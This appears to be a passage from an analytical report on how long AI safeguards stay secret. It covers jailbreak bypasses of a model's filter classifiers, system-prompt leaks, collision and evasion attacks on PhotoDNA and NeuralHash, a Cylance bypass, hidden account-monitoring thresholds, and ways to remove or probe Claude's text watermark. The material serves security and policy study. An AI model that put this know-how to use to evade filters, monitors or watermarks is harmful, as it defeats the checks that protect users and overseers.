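Private reporting also leaves gaps in the record of how long safeguards last, so the absence of a public bypass is weak evidence that nobody has one. That evidence was even weaker for Fable 5 on June 30, when Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. Expert testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one, but the public had had less than four days.

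### Bypass without recovery

The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filter without needing to learn exactly what made it block a request. They knew the filter existed, as did anyone who had seen one of its notices, and Anthropic had published the general design months earlier. The trained classifiers and their exact threshold for blocking a request were still secret when Anthropic took the model offline.

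The first narrow bypass of Fable 5 took at most two days, but no outsider is known to have reconstructed its classifiers. This fits the prediction from security theory that bypassing a safeguard takes less time than reconstructing it. The fullest public description of what the classifiers block is the one Anthropic chose to publish in July.

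## Secrets that lasted and how to estimate a typical lifespan

A list of uncovered safeguards makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it leaves out the ones that are still secret. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, have apparently stayed secret for almost six months, so they don't appear on any such list.

Averaging only the secrets that have been uncovered can greatly underestimate how long a typical secret lasts. Suppose 100 developers each hide a safeguard on the same day, and the risk of discovery is the same every day and low enough for half the secrets to last more than a year. After 30 days, outsiders will have uncovered five or six of them. The average lifespan of those five or six will be about 15 days, because none of them can have lasted longer than 30.

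Real lists have the same problem. A list made in mid-2024 would have included Bing Chat's system prompt, which became public within two days. It would have left out ChatGPT's block on certain names, which had probably been running for months but didn't draw wide attention until that November.

There is also an opposite error, because a discovery may become public long after it is made. People who profit from a bypass or report it privately may never announce it, so some safeguards that seem intact are probably already broken. This probably distorts bypass dates more than prompt-leak dates, because people who extract a prompt usually want credit for it, while a bypass may stop working once the developer hears of it.

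The two errors may not cancel out. We can partly correct the first with arithmetic, but correcting the second requires information that only the people keeping quiet have.

### Counting the secrets that haven't come out

Medical researchers face the first problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know how long each of those patients has survived so far, but not how long they will live. Researchers usually handle this with a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, which also works for secrets.

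In a hypothetical set of ten safeguards, outsiders uncovered six, after 1, 1, 2, 4, 30 and 400 days. The other four are still secret after 300, 500, 600 and 700 days. The median of the six known lifespans is 3 days, halfway between the middle values of 2 and 4.

The Kaplan-Meier method uses all ten safeguards. For each day on which someone uncovered a safeguard, it calculates the fraction of those still secret just before that day that remained secret after it. Multiplying the fractions up to and including a given day gives the estimated share of safeguards that last beyond that day.

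| Day | Still secret just before | Uncovered that day | Fraction surviving | Estimated share still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 400 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 37.5% |

Five safeguards are still hidden after day 30, but the calculation for day 400 includes only four. The other has existed for just 300 days, so nobody knows whether it will stay hidden until day 400. The estimate still counts it as a survivor in the first four rows.

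The median is the first day on which the share falls to 50% or lower. That is day 30, ten times the median for the six uncovered cases alone.

The 30-day median could easily change, though. The estimated share of safeguards still secret stays at exactly 50% from day 30 until day 400, so adding an eleventh safeguard that was still secret after 700 days would raise the median to 400 days. If a criminal had secretly broken the 300-day safeguard on day 10, the median would be 10 days. With only ten cases, a 95% confidence interval for the share that lasts beyond day 30 runs from about 19% to 81%.

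The method also assumes safeguards that drop out of observation were no closer to discovery than the rest. If a company revealed a secret because outsiders were about to find it, this assumption would be false and the method would overestimate lifespans.

Compiling the list of ten is a harder problem, because outsiders can only include safeguards they know exist. If a developer has announced a safeguard, they can list it and wait to see when somebody learns its contents. The method is therefore much better suited to estimating how long recovery takes than how long detection takes.

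### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft's PhotoDNA has one of the longest histories of any secret filter. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid to find known images of child sexual abuse. It turns a picture into a *perceptual hash*, a string of numbers that should stay nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. An online service can then compare each upload with a list of hashes without storing illegal images. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) explains that companies license PhotoDNA under non-disclosure agreements and receive the list of hashes in confidence.

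Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, but outsiders have learned it in stages. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), investigators had a likely description as early as 2014, and a working copy leaked in 2021. The code used in that paper came from forensic software installers that anyone could download. In March 2026, *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) gave the first full mathematical description. Its version of the algorithm produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA for a large collection of test images.

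PhotoDNA's secret lasted about 5, 12 or 17 years, depending on whether it counts as uncovered once outsiders have a probable outline, a program they can run, or a complete explanation. A survival calculation that uses any of these figures needs to apply the same standard to every other case.

All three figures are much higher than those for chatbot prompts, but the secrecy hid serious weaknesses. Within minutes on a laptop, Deryck and colleagues could alter a picture slightly so that PhotoDNA no longer recognised it, or make an innocent picture match a forbidden one. Knowing the algorithm made this much faster than in earlier work. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found faults without using the design. They ran unaltered photographs through the leaked program and needed only about 25,000 to 131,000 hashes to find different pictures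 with nearly identical results. They confirmed these findings for the version now in use.

Secrecy also made PhotoDNA's accuracy hard to check. A European Commission report put its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to a 2019 report by Farid that didn't explain how he got it, and they knew of no rigorous independent test that confirmed it. Athalye, who has written about reconstructing rough images from PhotoDNA hashes, thought the closed design was probably why so few researchers had studied it. The people with the most to gain from evading PhotoDNA would not have published anything, so nobody can say when someone first succeeded.

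Apple's NeuralHash lasted a much shorter time once people knew about it. On 5 August 2021 (New America, *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*, 2021), Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, to check photos against a list of known abuse images. Thirteen days later, a developer posted a working reconstruction, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Another user then produced two different images with the same hash, which took only hours according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the final one.

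The developer had found the code in an older release of the iPhone's software. The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021) reported that it had apparently been on devices since at least 14 December 2020. NeuralHash was therefore on customers' phones for 234 days before the announcement without any known public notice, and was found 13 days after it. The code was just as easy to extract in January as in August, so it most likely went unnoticed earlier because nobody had a reason to look.

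Apple later withdrew the plan, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that NeuralHash is still on all of the company's devices. Although its design is public, they say Apple has not disclosed what it does there now.

Cylance's antivirus product is a less useful example of a lasting secret. It used a trained model to judge whether a program was malicious. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, reported that on 18 July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass the product without first telling Cylance. This gives an end date, but we don't know how long Skylight had worked on the problem or whether criminals had solved it earlier.

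To repair its exposed model, Cylance added checks against tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to exploit. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, thought these changes should stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find. But it expected no easy solution, because the flaw was an example of a weakness common to machine learning.

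### Thresholds, monitoring rules and legal redactions

The rules AI developers use to monitor accounts may be among today's better-kept secrets. For example, no outsider is known to have worked out the risk thresholds at which OpenAI reviews a user more closely. But the account of them that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra dates only from September 2026, so it supports a lifespan of only three months so far.

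OpenAI also says that the thresholds keep changing, which makes their age hard to define. If every change creates a new secret, no threshold can get old. If changes are ignored, a researcher who discovers last year's number is counted as having uncovered the secret, even though OpenAI no longer uses that number. A sensible compromise is to reset a threshold's age only when a change makes the old knowledge useless to an attacker.

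Disclosure laws can allow secrets of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe in the published version the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep that information for five years.

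A developer could plausibly use the public safety ground to withhold the score at which a classifier blocks a request. The law does not require developers to publish their system prompts or filter rules.

The duty to describe redactions helps in estimating lifespans because each redaction is a secret with a known starting date, which outsiders can list before anyone uncovers it. The list would still omit safeguards that never appeared in the document, and vague descriptions may not show whether two redactions hide the same thing.

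### A public method with a secret key

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude's text watermark, a statistical pattern in Claude's choice of words. It named the method and kept a key secret, much as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026.

Anthropic announced the watermark on a help page that PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* dates to 10 August. News reports such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) appeared the next day. Anthropic published its technical account, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), on 14 August, four days after the help page and three days after the first news reports.

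Anthropic chose when to reveal the method, so this gap doesn't measure how long the method could have stayed secret. The technical account still referred to "future Claude models", so outsiders probably had no watermarked text to study.

#### How the key works

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). A language model often has several good candidates for the next word and normally picks among them at random. SynthID-Text draws some candidates in the usual way and then runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the key and the last few words of text determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

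Suppose that Claude is equally likely to call the weather "overcast" or "grey", and that the software runs a single round with two candidates. Half the time the candidates are the same word, and the winner has a 50% chance of scoring 1. When they differ, the winner has a 75% chance of scoring 1, because only one of the two words needs to score 1. The winner's average score is therefore 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a word chosen without the watermark.

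Someone with the key can recompute these scores and add them up. Over 100 such choices, the expected total is 62.5 with the watermark and 50 without it, and the unwatermarked total typically varies by about 5 through chance. Over 400 choices, the expected totals are 250 and 200, and the unwatermarked total varies by only about 10. Longer texts therefore give stronger evidence. Someone who guesses the wrong key will get about half the maximum score whether or not the text has a watermark.

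If only one word will do, all the candidates are the same and the tournament adds no watermark. Code and short factual answers therefore carry little of it. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. With 1% false positives allowed, they detected 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They did little better than chance on code, even with the key.

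#### What the key protects

Checking a text for the watermark requires the key. The same key creates the watermark, so anyone who stole it could also forge the watermark in text that Claude never wrote. Anthropic could switch to a new key, but older texts would still carry the old watermark, and Anthropic could no longer trust a match with the stolen key.

People can remove the watermark without the key, but they can't check whether they have succeeded. Anthropic says that light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place but that a complete rewrite destroys it. Earlier research cited by Nemecek and colleagues found that paraphrasing and translation greatly weaken a watermark. One GitHub tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 bookmarks within a week of the announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

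People trying to remove a watermark could use a detector to test whether they had succeeded. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some business customers, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It plans to widen access, which would help honest users verify texts but would also let people trying to remove the watermark test their results.

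#### What outsiders can learn without it

Anthropic says its watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens to Claude's text. Anyone can check this by inspecting the text and counting the tokens they pay for, and Nemecek and colleagues report that checks so far agree with Anthropic's statement. They think outsiders can verify little else about the system in use.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) got somewhat further two months later. The audit looked for word preferences that changed with the preceding text, as they would if a watermark key controlled them. Ten versions of a published test of this type found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. One possible reason, suggested by experiments on an open model, is that the software treats text copied from the prompt as already used and so leaves out the watermark exactly where the test looks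 for it.

In a redesigned test, the share of Fable 5.1's favourite word varied by 57 percentage points with the context, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. Despite looking like a detection, the result was inconclusive under the audit's own rules because Fable 5.1 had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly. In a similar test, the share varied by 59 points for an open model without a watermark.

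By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as watermarked. The EU had given companies until 2 December to bring older models into line, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported. The best evidence came when Desyatirikov repeated the same prompts and found that the variation in Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 points to 47, in a pattern close to Fable 5.1's. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost none, for reasons that remained unclear. Desyatirikov concluded that the most plausible explanation was a watermark with keys shared between models.

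An outsider had probably detected the watermark after many thousands of queries, but its maker had already announced it, and the comparison depended on Anthropic's list of which models had it. Detecting an unannounced watermark would have been much harder, because nobody would have known when to run the before and after tests. The audit did not try to recover the key, and nobody is known to have recovered it in the three months since Fable 5.1 came out.

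*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a way for a trusted third party to recognise a watermark from the text alone, without the key. If such methods become reliable on commercial models, keeping the key secret will no longer limit who can check a text, though it may still prevent forgery.

#### Secrets beyond the key

Anthropic has also kept the watermark's settings private, including its strength, the number of preceding words it uses and the detector's calibration. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish their main settings. They argue that this would reveal nothing about the key and would not make the watermark easier to remove, since the attacks that work don't use the settings. Their argument is convincing for removal but less so for forgery. Desyatirikov warns that even a test for whether a watermark is present can help someone who wants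 to steal it, and knowing the settings would presumably help more.

How Anthropic assigns its keys matters more to users. The company says the watermark can't identify a person or organisation. But if it gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text to its source by checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues write that no outside experiment can rule this out, and they call for independent audits. The later audit suggests a partial test may be possible. Two customers could run the same prompts and compare the patterns, and a clear difference would give them reason to suspect separate keys. Nobody has reported trying this, and because the result for Haiku 4.5 is unexplained, finding no difference would prove little.

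### What long-lived secrets have in common

Five features seem to go with a long life, but the evidence for each is weak.

| Feature | Supporting case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low interest | NeuralHash: 234 days before Apple's announcement, 13 days after | one case, and an earlier finder may have kept quiet |
| Few users affected | ChatGPT's name block: probably 11 months or more | the starting date is a guess |
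| No reply to probes | OpenAI's account thresholds: about three months so far | too recent, and nobody is known to have made a serious attempt |
| Location on a server | Fable 5's classifiers: almost six months so far | DALL-E 2's hidden additions also ran on a server and lasted less than a day |
| Frequent change | none with a clear result | Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat lasted two days at most |

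NeuralHash provides the best of this evidence because its code stayed the same while public interest changed. The other rows compare different products, which also differ in age, fame and the skill of their attackers.

PhotoDNA doesn't fit the pattern well. Hundreds of companies use it, and copies were available in other firms' software, much as GitHub's and Apple's word lists were available on customers' devices. It is also hard to change, because a new function would make every existing list of hashes obsolete. Yet a full description took 17 years to appear. The licence agreements may have helped keep it secret. The subject may have helped too, since few researchers want to work near illegal images and the law limits what they can handle. Both explanations are guesses based on one product.

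The features also tend to occur together. OpenAI's account thresholds run on a server, produce no visible response until a penalty arrives, change often and affect few users. If they are still secret in 2030, it will be hard to say which feature protected them. A developer could find out by hiding two similar harmless rules in the same product, announcing only one of them, and recording how long the details of each stay secret.
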